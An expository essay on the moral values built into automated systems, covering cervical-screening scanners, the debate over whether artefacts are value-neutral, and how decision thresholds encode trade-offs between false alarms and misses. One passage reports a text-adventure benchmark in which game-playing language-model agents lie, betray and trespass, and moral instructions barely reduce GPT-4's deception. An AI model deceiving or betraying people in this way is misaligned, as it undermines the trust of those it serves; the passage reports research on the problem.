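# Moral values built into automation, and how far moral decisions are handed to machines

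## What it means to build values into automation and to hand decisions to it

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do. Some of that work consists of decisions that affect other people's health, money or liberty. When a machine takes on such work, its design includes somebody's view of what matters, often as a number in the settings, and some of the deciding moves from a person to the machine. Both are easy to see in cervical screening.

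### A scanner that reads cells

In a Pap test, a laboratory examines cells from a woman's cervix for changes that could lead to cancer. For decades, people read every slide by eye at a microscope. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) describes the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler, a machine that can take over part of this work. It scans each slide at several magnifications, scores each field of view, and combines the scores into a number from 0 to 1 that ranks the slide by how likely it is to contain a significant abnormality. The laboratory can report the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, as negative and archive them without anyone looking at them. The rest go to human readers, ranked by score.

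We can ask which moral assumptions this program contains and, separately, how much of the decision it makes. Either can change without the other. If the laboratory keeps the same cut-off score but asks a reader to glance at every slide below it, the assumption stays the same and the machine decides less. If the laboratory instead lowers the cut-off and lets the machine go on clearing slides alone, the laboratory will miss fewer diseased slides, but its readers will have more slides to read. The assumption has then changed, but the machine still makes the final decision on the slides it clears.

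### Values in the design

A value judgement is a claim about what is good or bad, or what ought to be done, rather than what is the case. A single technical sentence can contain both kinds of claim. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) was a British randomised trial of automated screening on samples from more than 72,000 women. The FocalPoint machine marked 22% of its slides as needing no further review and, according to the trial's summary, missed "only 3.1%" of the detected cases of precancerous change serious enough to treat. The figure is a measurement, but the word "only" is a value judgement, and perhaps a sound one, since clearing those slides by machine saved money and staff time. By the summary's estimate, having people read all the slides would be the better buy for a health service willing to pay £2,500 for each additional case found. Whether that is too much to pay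 is also a value judgement, which examining cells cannot settle.

A built-in value is a value judgement that a system's design carries out, whether or not anyone intended or stated it. In the scanner, that judgement is in the threshold, the score above which the system treats a case as positive. A lower threshold produces more false positives (false alarms) and fewer false negatives (real cases that the system misses), and a short calculation can convert any threshold into an implied number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. An engineer who picks a threshold because it looks about right has still made that trade-off. A program that puts patients' names in alphabetical order involves no such judgement, because two designers with opposite moral views would have no reason to write it differently.

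In an assisted decision, a person decides using information or advice from a machine. In a delegated decision, the machine decides and acts without a person approving the individual case. The *Product Classification* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates screening devices, describes an example of assistance, a newer type of slide-imaging system that uses artificial intelligence to select areas of interest and present them to a reader, who interprets them. FocalPoint makes delegated decisions about its lowest-scoring slides and, in the same run, assists human readers by ranking the rest. Researchers have also built scales with many more than two levels.

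The line between assisting a decision and taking it over is not always clear, though, because an assisted decision can include a delegated one. Pantanowitz and colleagues report that when a machine guides the reader to suspicious fields, the reader examines about 70% less of the cell surface on each negative slide. The reader still signs off the result and can go back over the whole slide, but in practice the machine mostly determines which areas go unexamined.

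Assistance is not automatically the cautious choice either. In the trial by Kitchener and colleagues, readers with machine guidance were 8% less sensitive than manual readers in finding treatable precancer, mostly because they failed to recognise abnormalities the machine had shown them. The researchers concluded against assisted reading and in favour of the no-review option, though the comparison somewhat favours delegation because the machine cleared only the slides it had scored as least suspicious. Newer software has done better as an assistant. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports a randomised trial at four Chinese centres in which sensitivity rose from 71.3% to 85.7% with assistance. The four readers were not experts and may have had more to gain.

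### Moral sensitivity in people and in machines

A built-in value can stay in place for years if nobody recognises it as a value. Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice that a situation or a design choice raises a moral question. The psychologist James Rest made it the first of four components of moral behaviour, followed by moral judgement, motivation and character. For an engineer choosing the scanner's threshold, sensitivity is noticing that some women with disease will receive a clean report. Judgement is working out which threshold would be right. Motivation is caring more about getting it right than about the release date, and character is holding to that threshold when a manager pushes back.

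Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviewed two decades of attempts to measure the first component. She opens with the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. A recall coordinator at Ford looked at the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out car in which people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that he had started the job with a concern for human welfare that woke him at night, but that over time thinking about people's lives had become a "fairly removed, dispassionate process". On Rest's scheme, he had become less likely to notice moral issues, though his capacity to reason about right and wrong may have been intact.

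The order of the components is logical rather than chronological. As Jordan reports, Rest and his co-workers held that the four influence one another, and studies have found only a moderate relation between how well people notice moral issues and how well they reason about them. Researchers also disagree about what sensitivity includes. Some count only recognition of the issue, some add an emotional response, and others add giving the issue importance. Recognition matters most for design, and people are inconsistent at it. In one study, television viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and named on average fewer than four of the eleven ethical issues the researchers were looking for, and fewer than two of the six affected parties. Training seems to help, since third-year dental students spotted the ethical issues in a consultation better than first-years did. Neither group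 was designing software, so the numbers cannot be applied to engineers, but they are a reason not to assume that a competent professional will notice the moral side of a technical choice unprompted.

Researchers now also apply the term "moral sensitivity" to machines. Graff (2024) describes it as a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant, and how, and doubts that the artificial moral agents proposed so far could fully have it. This skill concerns the facts of a case, while the engineer's moral sensitivity concerns what a design assumes. Either can exist without the other. The cell scanner has no sensitivity to moral facts, but it applies a built-in value to every slide. A chatbot might pick out each relevant fact in a patient's story and still rely on a ranking of goods that nobody at the company ever examined.

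*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared how well six language models and ordinary people identify the morally relevant facts of a situation. On tidy moral vignettes from earlier research, human raters judged four of the six models better than people. On new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people.

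A year later, much the same team reached a more hopeful result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 short cases, first clean and then with noise (emotional stories, irrelevant details, unrelated chat logs). They compared each model's lists of relevant features on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for answers to unrelated cases. A much smaller model scored about as low as unrelated cases in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

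This does not quite overturn the 2025 finding, because the newer test compares a model's later lists with its first without checking whether the first was right. As Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that gave bland, generic answers would look perfectly stable. By contrast, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant passages can shift models' moral judgements considerably. Both results could hold, since sensitivity and judgement are different components, so a model may list the same features but weigh them differently.

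*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) notes that nobody has a general method for identifying morally relevant features, so tests cover only the features their designers thought of. A test therefore can't reveal that a system overlooks a feature if the test's designers overlooked it too.

### What it means for a computer to decide

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, drew two distinctions that still help answer the objection that it is too loose to say a scanner "decides".

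The first concerns the meaning of "decision". In the narrow sense, making a decision is just selecting a course of action, as when someone is asked to pick any card and picks one. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating the possible courses of action and weighing them before choosing. A sceptic can say that computers decide only in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does. Moor replies with Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers. It looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position with a weighted formula, and chose a move accordingly. It adjusted the weights by playing many games, some against itself, until it beat a champion. The program therefore did the investigating and weighing that the broad sense requires, as well as the selecting. A person could in principle play by the same formula, only more slowly, and no one would deny that the person was making decisions.

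Moor thinks deciding need not be conscious, because so much human deciding isn't. People choose food and clothes without knowing what moved them, and drivers make complicated choices in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. A critic could reply that the driver is still a conscious being, and that only conscious beings can decide. But the examples do show that not every decision has to be a conscious one, and describing automated systems requires no more than that. Saying that the scanner decides means that its process selects what happens to the slide, which can be true whether or not the scanner is conscious. Nor does it imply that the scanner is to blame, since on Moor's account computers of this kind cause outcomes without being morally or legally responsible for them.

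The scanner only partly fits the broad sense of a decision. It examines fields, scores them, combines the scores and sorts the slide. It weighs evidence about cells, but it does not compare the harm of a missed cancer with the harm of a false alarm. People made that comparison, or neglected to, when they set the threshold. In these terms, a built-in value is a part of a broad decision that someone made in advance for every case.

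Moor draws a second distinction, between the ability to make decisions and the power to make them, to answer the objection that people decide and merely use computers to do it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only the person holding the office has the power to make them. Voters use the president to make decisions, yet the president still makes them. Moor thinks the same is true of a computer that people use to make decisions, and he concludes, "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

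In cervical screening, a machine's ability to assess slides was clearly separate from its power to clear them. FocalPoint scores every slide by the same method but may clear only some of them without review. In Britain, a trial first measured its ability. LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies All Clear Samples* reports that the National Health Service's cancer screening programmes then approved the no-review option on the strength of that trial.

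The vocabulary also helps identify cases where a machine has decided very little. Moor imagines a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only found the 20% of employees with the least seniority. People chose both the size of the layoff and the rule that the newest employees go first.

### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

A machine's ability to make good decisions is largely an empirical matter, and Moor noted that it is easiest to establish when decisions turn out clearly right or wrong, as with a bet on a horse. Where standards are fuzzy, assessing that ability depends more on the reasons behind a decision. The scanner involves both kinds of assessment, because biopsies can show whether it missed disease but not whether its threshold was the right one.

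That second matter calls for philosophical argument, which can also examine whether a machine can hold a value at all and what people may rightly hand over to it. Formal analysis makes the dispute more exact by working out what trade-off a given threshold implies, but it does not show whether the trade-off is a good one. Controlled experiments, which compare readers who see the machine's marks with readers who don't, are the best guide to cause and effect. But a few sessions in a study may bear little resemblance to the tenth year in a laboratory with a backlog. Records of systems in use reflect those real conditions, but so many things change at once that the cause of a failure can stay in dispute.

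Surveys and interviews can show what people notice, want and believe, though people don't always act accordingly. They can also reveal problems that error rates don't. For example, Kitchener and colleagues report that most of the screeners in the British trial found reading with the machine more monotonous and preferred to do it by hand.

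## Philosophical arguments over whether a machine can carry moral values

Anyone who says that a scanner's threshold contains a value judgement is taking a side in a long dispute about technology in general. Defenders of the neutrality thesis hold that artefacts, the objects people make to do a job, have no moral values, and that only the people who make and use them do. Someone can use a knife to commit murder or to peel an orange for a hungry person, and on this view the knife contributes nothing to the moral difference between the two acts.

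Defenders and critics of the neutrality thesis disagree over whether any value belongs to the object itself, once we have described what the people wanted and what happened. Defenders don't deny that machines have good and bad effects, or that designers act on their values. Tollon (2021) observes in *Artifacts and affordances* that nobody on either side thinks a gun contributes nothing to a killing. Heyndels (2023) adds in *Technology and Neutrality* that most participants take the thesis to mean that artefacts *cannot* carry moral values. A single artefact that did, even one that is only imaginable, would refute it, so critics can accept that most hammers are neutral.

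A speed limiter is a good test case because it works automatically and is easy to understand. Suppose one cuts a delivery van's engine power at 100 km/h, however hard the driver presses the pedal. What value, if any, does the limiter carry? Who could find that out? Could the value change if people started using the limiter for something else?

### Pitt's demand to see the value

The philosopher Joseph Pitt published the best-known defence of neutrality in 2014. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument as follows. If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, we must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts. We can't do this, so artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

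Pitt argues that we can't locate values in a built object, and imagines asking critics who call a road overpass racist to point to the racism in a drawing of it. They might point to the figure for the overpass's height, but the drawing has many other figures, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the page marks any of them as moral. Pitt finds no values in the finished structure either, because it consists of bricks, stones and pavement, and it makes no sense to ask what colour a value is or how much it weighs. Pitt also asks whose value it would be. A university's president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career.

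Pitt's challenge rests on his definition of a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, by a person or a group, that motivates action. By this definition, concrete and limiters have no values because they can't endorse anything. The company that fitted the limiter may value safety or low fuel bills, and finding out which means asking the company. Its managers' values can also change without any change to the limiter.

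Much of this seems right, but the argument depends heavily on its definition of a value. Heyndels objects that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness, not their act of endorsing it. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which at least leaves open whether a physical object could be such a basis.

The limiter also weakens the view that only uses have moral value. "Machines don't make you do anything," Pitt writes, and a person does choose to fire a gun. The van driver makes no comparable choice, because the limiter holds the van to 100 km/h whether or not the driver shares the company's priorities. Pitt could reply that the company is the real user. But then "use" means one decision to install a device that settles thousands of later cases without anyone choosing in any of them, which is close to what the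 critics mean by a value in the design.

### Winner's political artefacts and the Long Island bridges

Pitt took the overpass from the most famous example in the field, which appears in Winner (1980). *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* argued that a design can have consequences that come before any of its advertised uses. People who judge technology only by its use will miss those consequences, so they need to judge its design too. Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people.

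Winner's example is Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s. Some 200 overpasses crossed his parkways on Long Island, and a few had as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses chose the height to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, away from places such as Jones Beach.

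Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, found that the story of Moses's intention rested on two interviews in Caro's book, one of them with a planner speaking almost half a century after the event. Parkway rules across the country already barred buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Other roads led to the beaches. The historian Kenneth Jackson, quoted in City Journal, says Caro is wrong and cites the landscape architect in charge of the bridge designs as saying that cost determined their height. A bus company published a timetable for Jones Beach in the summer of 1937.

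The measurements, however, support Winner. Campanella (2017), a historian of city planning, reopened the question in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, Campanella compared 20 of Moses's original bridges on the Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. The bridges were unusually low, but why Moses built them that way is still in dispute.

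If the neutrality thesis is a claim about what is possible, the history hardly matters, because a hypothetical builder who did what Moses reportedly did would be an equally good counterexample. But the episode does make Pitt's demand look more reasonable, because historians have the clearances, the traffic rules, the timetables and the interviews, and still disagree about what the bridges were for.

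Winner also gave examples of harm that no one appeared to have intended. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, no one had alleged a plot. Similarly, buildings and buses shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly because designers had never considered their needs. A defender of neutrality will answer that the thesis has always allowed for such effects. But the harvester's effects followed from its size and price, and farmers would have produced much the same result by using it exactly as its makers recommended. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether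 an effect that a design produces so reliably should count as part of the design.

For Winner, the limiter matters because it moves authority over speed from the driver to whoever sets the cap. Anyone can see this by asking who can change the setting and who has to live with it. The politics would change if drivers gained control of the setting. But Winner warned that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and that most of that freedom disappears as investment and habit build up around the original choice.

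### What designers meant, or what the artefact makes likelier

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, tried to define when an artefact has a value of its own. As Tollon sets out their account, two conditions must hold. The designers must have made the artefact for the sake of that value, and the properties they gave it must be able to help achieve the value in suitable circumstances. A sea dike meets both conditions because its function is to protect people from floods, which is hardly distinguishable from keeping them safe. A kitchen knife may serve someone's health by cutting bread, but it does not embody the value of health, because its function is to cut and health is no part of that function.

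They also distinguish between the value designers intend, the value an artefact embodies and the value it realises in practice. If engineers built a dike of loose sand, they would intend safety, but the dike would not embody it. A sound dike might embody safety and still fail to realise it, if people felt so secure that they built houses where a great flood would reach them.

Like the dike, the van's limiter embodies safety if its designers made it to reduce road deaths and slower vans do kill fewer people. Someone with access to the design documents could confirm this. New uses would not change what the limiter embodies.

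Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, objects to both of those last results. According to Tollon, Klenk argues that nobody can observe a designer's intention, and that the same physical feature is compatible with many intentions. Documents help, but they can conflict. Suppose one firm designs a limiter to prevent deaths and another firm copies it part for part to save fuel. On Kroes and van de Poel's account, the two devices embody different values, even though a mechanic who examined both could not tell them apart.

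Klenk also objects that, on this account, an artefact's value cannot change because its history cannot, although the value can disappear if the artefact stops working. Suppose a leasing company discovers that it can lower the cap remotely and starts limiting the vans of customers who miss a payment to 30 km/h. The limiter has become a tool for collecting debts, but its embodied value is still safety. Kroes and van de Poel could reply that only the realised value has changed. This reply has some merit, because people often want to say that someone has perverted a thing made for a good purpose, but it is less helpful to a customer deciding whether to sign the lease.

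Klenk's alternative starts from affordances, a term the psychologist James Gibson coined for the actions that surroundings make possible for a creature. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal, so an affordance depends on the user as well as the object. In Klenk's view, an artefact carries a value when it enables actions that are themselves valuable. Klenk uses an analogy with colour to answer the objection, which a defender of neutrality might raise, that the value then lies in the use rather than the artefact. A thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions, and it stays red when nobody is looking. Similarly, an artefact can afford an action that no one ever performs.

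This account works better for the limiter. A test drive shows what the device makes more likely, without anyone having to consult the designers' papers. If the leasing company gains remote control, the same hardware affords coercion and so carries a different value. But the account may find too many values. A limiter also makes it more likely that parcels arrive late and that impatient drivers overtake, and almost any object makes some harm possible. Tollon therefore suggests grading affordances by their force, meaning how strongly an artefact invites or demands an action. For example, a handgun and an AK-47 both afford killing, but the AK-47 does so with more force. Researchers can measure force in some cases. Tollon cites a British change that enrolled workers in pensions unless they opted out, which raised participation among eligible private-sector employees by 37%. Similarly, a limiter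 that is on by default would presumably have more force than one the driver has to switch on.

An auditor examining a system already in use will probably get further with Klenk's account, since it asks about things that an auditor can test. For deciding whom to blame, the designers' purposes still matter, and Kroes and van de Poel keep them in view. (Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson's test for value-laden algorithms asks instead whether designers with different values would have reason to write the program differently.)

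### Miller on finding values and on how long they last

Miller offers a way to detect some values without the designers' testimony. If an artefact needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification, the artefact embodies the function's value. Miller's examples include city benches with high bars between the seats. If we ask why the bars are there, the answer is that they stop homeless people from sleeping on the bench.

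The test is reliable only if people search thoroughly for other justifications. For example, someone might say that the bars help elderly people stand up. The limiter clearly fails the test, because saving fuel is a reasonable justification for capping a van's speed. But Miller presents the principle as a sufficient condition, so failing it does not show that the limiter is neutral.

Pitt could also object that this is reasoning about an artefact, not observing a value in it. Miller replies that observation in science needs reasoning too. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's evidence for the electron would have been little more than a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. Heyndels thinks Miller's attempts to refute Pitt fail, but reaches a conclusion similar to Miller's with a different argument. Describing an overpass only by its stone and dimensions leaves out what makes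 it an overpass, which is that people made it to do something. Biologists and social scientists identify functions empirically all the time, and Heyndels argues that we can identify an artefact's values through its functions, including harmful functions that nobody intended.

The other half of Pitt's conclusion is that any values in artefacts are there only trivially. Pitt borrows from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued that scientists cannot decide from evidence alone how sure they must be before accepting a hypothesis, because that depends on how bad it would be to accept a false one or reject a true one. Engineers considering a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings must likewise decide how much proof of safety to require. Pitt accepts this but thinks that it is true of every human decision, and that calling technology value-laden therefore adds nothing.

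The scanner's threshold is such a case. Pitt could agree that it reflects a value judgement but insist that the judgement belongs to the people who set the threshold, so the disagreement over built-in values is narrower than it first appears.

Miller replies that artefacts last. A decision built into a machine can stay in force after the person who made it has died and after society has rejected the values behind it. Replacing the machine may be extremely expensive, as rebuilding the New York subway for passengers who cannot climb stairs would be. It may also require knowledge that no one has any more. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that ran on eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal. So saying that the machine carries the value tells us something about the future that a description of the original decision leaves out.

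Customs and laws can last for centuries too, and Miller concedes that they may be hard to change. But people can read a law and repeal it, whereas a number in an undocumented program may remain after everyone who knew its purpose is gone. How well the argument applies to the limiter depends on its design. A mechanical limiter might hold its cap for the life of the van, but an owner could quickly change a software setting. Durability is therefore better as a reason to care about built-in values than as a test of whether they exist.

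A device can also fall behind as people's values change. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) points out that sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technology only with the energy transition.

Pitt also worries that people who reject neutrality will blame machines for their own choices. Miller answers that arms makers use neutrality to escape blame too, by saying they merely supply tools. Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, later admitted exploiting technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral. Since people can use either view as an excuse, the risk of excuses is a poor guide to which view is true. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, criticise Pitt and defend value sensitive design, in which designers consider moral values as they build. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025),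 in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess a debate between Pitt and David Morrow over values in technology and moral responsibility.

### Software that ranks options

Most of these arguments concern objects that do not choose anything. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) say that artificial agents, programs that pursue goals without a person directing each step, are different. Pitt ties values to preferring some states of affairs and acting to bring them about, which a bridge does not do. An artificial agent ranks its options and acts on the ranking, so Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that if the ranking is a moral one, the agent has a value by Pitt's own definition.

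On this view, a machine carries moral values only if it contains a model of morality that affects what it chooses. A cash machine gives customers the right money, but nothing inside it represents honesty, so it does not qualify. One way to supply such a model is an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores each available action for immorality. The higher the score, the more the program lowers the reward it expects from that action, and the less likely it is to choose it. Another way is to instruct a language model to behave morally.

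The evidence comes from a 2023 benchmark of 134 text adventure games, in which players can often get ahead by lying or killing. A game-playing agent with an artificial conscience did better than the same kind of agent without one on ten of thirteen moral measures, and worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. Giving GPT-4 moral instructions improved its results on every measure except deception, where it did marginally worse. These are old models in fictional settings, so the results are weak evidence of how agents behave at work. But they show that adding a moral component can change an agent's choices in a broadly predictable direction.

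This partly meets Pitt's demand to be shown the value, because a critic can now point to the immorality score. An engineer can change only that score and see whether the agent starts to steal. Pitt might say that the score is one more number, like the height on the drawing, and ask what makes it moral, but this empirical test distinguishes it from the other numbers by its effect on the agent's behavior.

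Swoboda and Lauwaert's argument does not settle the matter on Pitt's terms, because Pitt's definition requires an endorsement by an individual or a group, and ranking an option first may not amount to endorsing it. Pitt could say that the endorsement came from the people who labelled the training examples or wrote the instructions. But people also get many of their values from others, so the origin of a machine's values can't by itself decide whether the machine endorses them. The remaining question is whether endorsement requires more than ranking and acting, such as consciousness. Swoboda and Lauwaert don't claim that their agents are conscious, so a reader who thinks endorsement needs consciousness will conclude that they are describing something other than values.

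They also make a less demanding argument that doesn't depend on agents. They say Pitt takes the word "in" too literally, and that critics need only show that a design gives good reason to expect effects in line with a value. A dike passes that test, and so does a limiter, although the limiter only compares the van's speed with a fixed number. The cell scanner belongs with the cash machine by the stricter standard, but its threshold is enough to pass this test.

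## Formal analysis of how thresholds and targets contain value judgements

Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson proposed a test for value judgements in algorithms that doesn't depend on the neutrality thesis. People who disagree about whether a machine can carry a value may therefore still agree about which parts of its design depend on one. Under the test, an algorithm contains an essential value judgement if, everything else being equal, designers who accept different value judgements would have a rational reason to design it differently, or to choose different algorithms for the same problem. We don't need to know what the real designer was thinking to apply it. We imagine two competent designers who agree on all the facts but disagree about what matters, and consider whether they would have reason to write different programs.

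### Applying the test

According to Kraemer and colleagues, a decision aid that ranks options by how well they serve goals the user has entered contains no essential value judgement, and neither does alphabetical sorting. The aid's output includes value judgements such as "option X is the best", but they are all hypothetical in Kant's sense, meaning that each holds only for someone with a certain goal. "Don't study philosophy if you wish to become rich" is good advice even from someone who despises wealth, and a designer who despises wealth would have no reason to program the aid differently. Kraemer and colleagues make an exception for an aid whose reasoning is too complicated for its users to follow, since they can then only obey it or ignore it. This exception is hard to reconcile with their own test, because complexity alone gives designers with different values no reason to write different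 programs.

An algorithm that only outputs a measurement can also contain a value judgement. Kraemer and colleagues' main example is software that estimates the volume of blood in the heart from a magnetic resonance scan. Blood looks lighter than heart muscle on the scan, so the program counts the pixels that are brighter than some threshold. But the image is noisy and the border between light and dark is blurred. If the engineer raises the threshold, fewer pixels count as blood and the estimated volume falls. This doesn't change the diagnosis of a clearly healthy or clearly diseased heart, but it can decide the diagnosis in a borderline case. The threshold can't be derived from first principles, and engineers typically choose one that seems reasonable.

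The heart contains a definite amount of blood, so checking the program against a better measurement would help show which threshold gets closest to it and make the choice less arbitrary. Some error would remain, though, and a designer who worries most about missed disease would want it to fall on a different side from one who worries most about needless surgery.

Software companies also reuse components, and the specification of an image-processing component rarely records which direction of error its threshold favours. The same component could therefore cause more false alarms in one product and more misses in another, for instance if a small volume is the warning sign in one and a large volume in the other.

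### The best threshold for given costs

For a program that estimates probabilities, we can calculate how the best threshold depends on values. Suppose that a patient has the disease with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, in any unit that includes everything we care about, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Treating the patient as positive is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Treating the patient as negative is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The positive decision is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which happens when

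p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5.

In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 have a 0.6 risk of having a disease, 200 have a risk of 0.2 and 700 have a risk of 0.02. On average, 60 patients in the first group, 40 in the second and 14 in the third will have the disease. A threshold of 0.5 selects only the first group, and a threshold of 0.1 also selects the second.

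| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated as positive | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms | 40 | 200 |
| Missed cases | 54 | 14 |
| Total cost if a miss counts nine times a false alarm | 526 | 326 |
| Total cost if they count equally | 94 | 214 |

Each threshold is best under a different set of values. Two doctors could agree on every risk and every count in the table and still want different thresholds, and more data about these patients would not resolve their disagreement.

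The two thresholds differ only in how they treat the 200 patients in the middle group. Selecting those patients adds 160 false alarms and prevents 40 misses, so it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who puts the ratio at five and one who puts it at forty would make the same choice in this clinic. Designers with different values therefore don't always have a reason to build different systems, and a threshold may reveal only a rough range for the values behind it.

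Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be right to act as if something is true when it is probably false. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose the whole sum if the payment were fraudulent. On Elkan's illustrative figures, refusing a $100 payment is better once the chance of fraud passes roughly 15%, and refusing a $1,000 payment is better once it passes about 4%, so a single threshold would be wrong for most payments.

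Even correct decisions can lead to harm, since treatment harms some of the patients who need it. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) account for this in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, using the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, and estimate it at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected cancer and 5% for unnecessary surgery. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points, and the best threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

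Wynants and colleagues compare the 6% threshold with the one that produced the fewest errors in their data, which was 31%. In a group of 1,000 women with the same cancer rate, the 6% threshold would miss about 8 cancers and raise about 230 false alarms, while the 31% threshold would miss about 50 and raise about 90. The aim of minimising errors contains a value judgement. As Wynants and colleagues note, it treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which is rarely appropriate in medicine.

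The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30 out of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 30% have the disease. The cervical scanner's score, for example, only ranks slides, so the laboratory would have to find out how often slides near the cut-off show disease before anyone could read a trade-off from it. But real models can come fairly close to the formula. In *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism-screening models, the best thresholds for one model were 0.48, 0.34 and 0.14 when a miss counted one, two and five times as much as a false alarm. The formula gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

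A program usually has a threshold even if its designer never chose one. Elkan explains that standard learning methods aim to maximize accuracy, so with two classes they implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. An engineer can also change the effective threshold by changing the training data. By Elkan's theorem, removing eight out of every nine healthy examples should make a program with a threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were 0.1. Elkan recommends against this practice, partly because it has little effect on some common learning methods. But where it does work, an auditor who looked only at the settings would misjudge the values built into the system.

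### The target and the features

The test for essential value judgements compares algorithms that do the same job, so it is easy to overlook the values involved in choosing the job. Suppose that a hospital wants to find the patients who most need extra care. Its records contain no column for need, so the designers must predict something else, such as emergency admissions, deaths or future spending. Each is a matter of fact, but designers who disagree about what counts as need will have reason to choose different ones. (A US care-management algorithm predicted spending, and a UK liver-transplant score counted only the benefit expected over five years.)

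A more accurate model doesn't solve this problem. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* discusses programs that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody has complete data on who commits crimes, so designers use rearrests, and the arrest records reflect bias against Black people. Even a program that predicted rearrest perfectly would reproduce that bias.

Designers must also decide which features of a person the system may use. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the equation that doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, which helps determine who is eligible for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the equation according to whether the patient was Black, because this brought the estimates closer to direct measurements. In 2020, major hospitals began to challenge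 the adjustment, concerned that it delayed Black patients' access to transplants and treated race as a biological category. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance performance and equity. The accuracy of each equation could be measured, but deciding how much accuracy to give up for equity required a value judgement.

Leaving a feature out can also do harm. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes this partly to a preference for simple theories among researchers who took the male body as the standard. The researchers had to decide which differences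 were worth checking for, and that depended on whose risks they had in mind, so their mistake involved a value judgement as well as a factual error.

The choice of features matters even when the probabilities are calibrated. CA125 is a protein that doctors measure in the blood to look for signs of ovarian cancer. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, report that a 45-year-old woman with a slightly raised level has an estimated risk of 0.6%, while a 70-year-old with the same level has a risk of 3.1%. A model that ignored age would give both women the same figure, which could be correct on average for everyone with their test result. If the threshold for referral were 3%, that model would refer both women or neither, while a model that included age would refer only the older woman.

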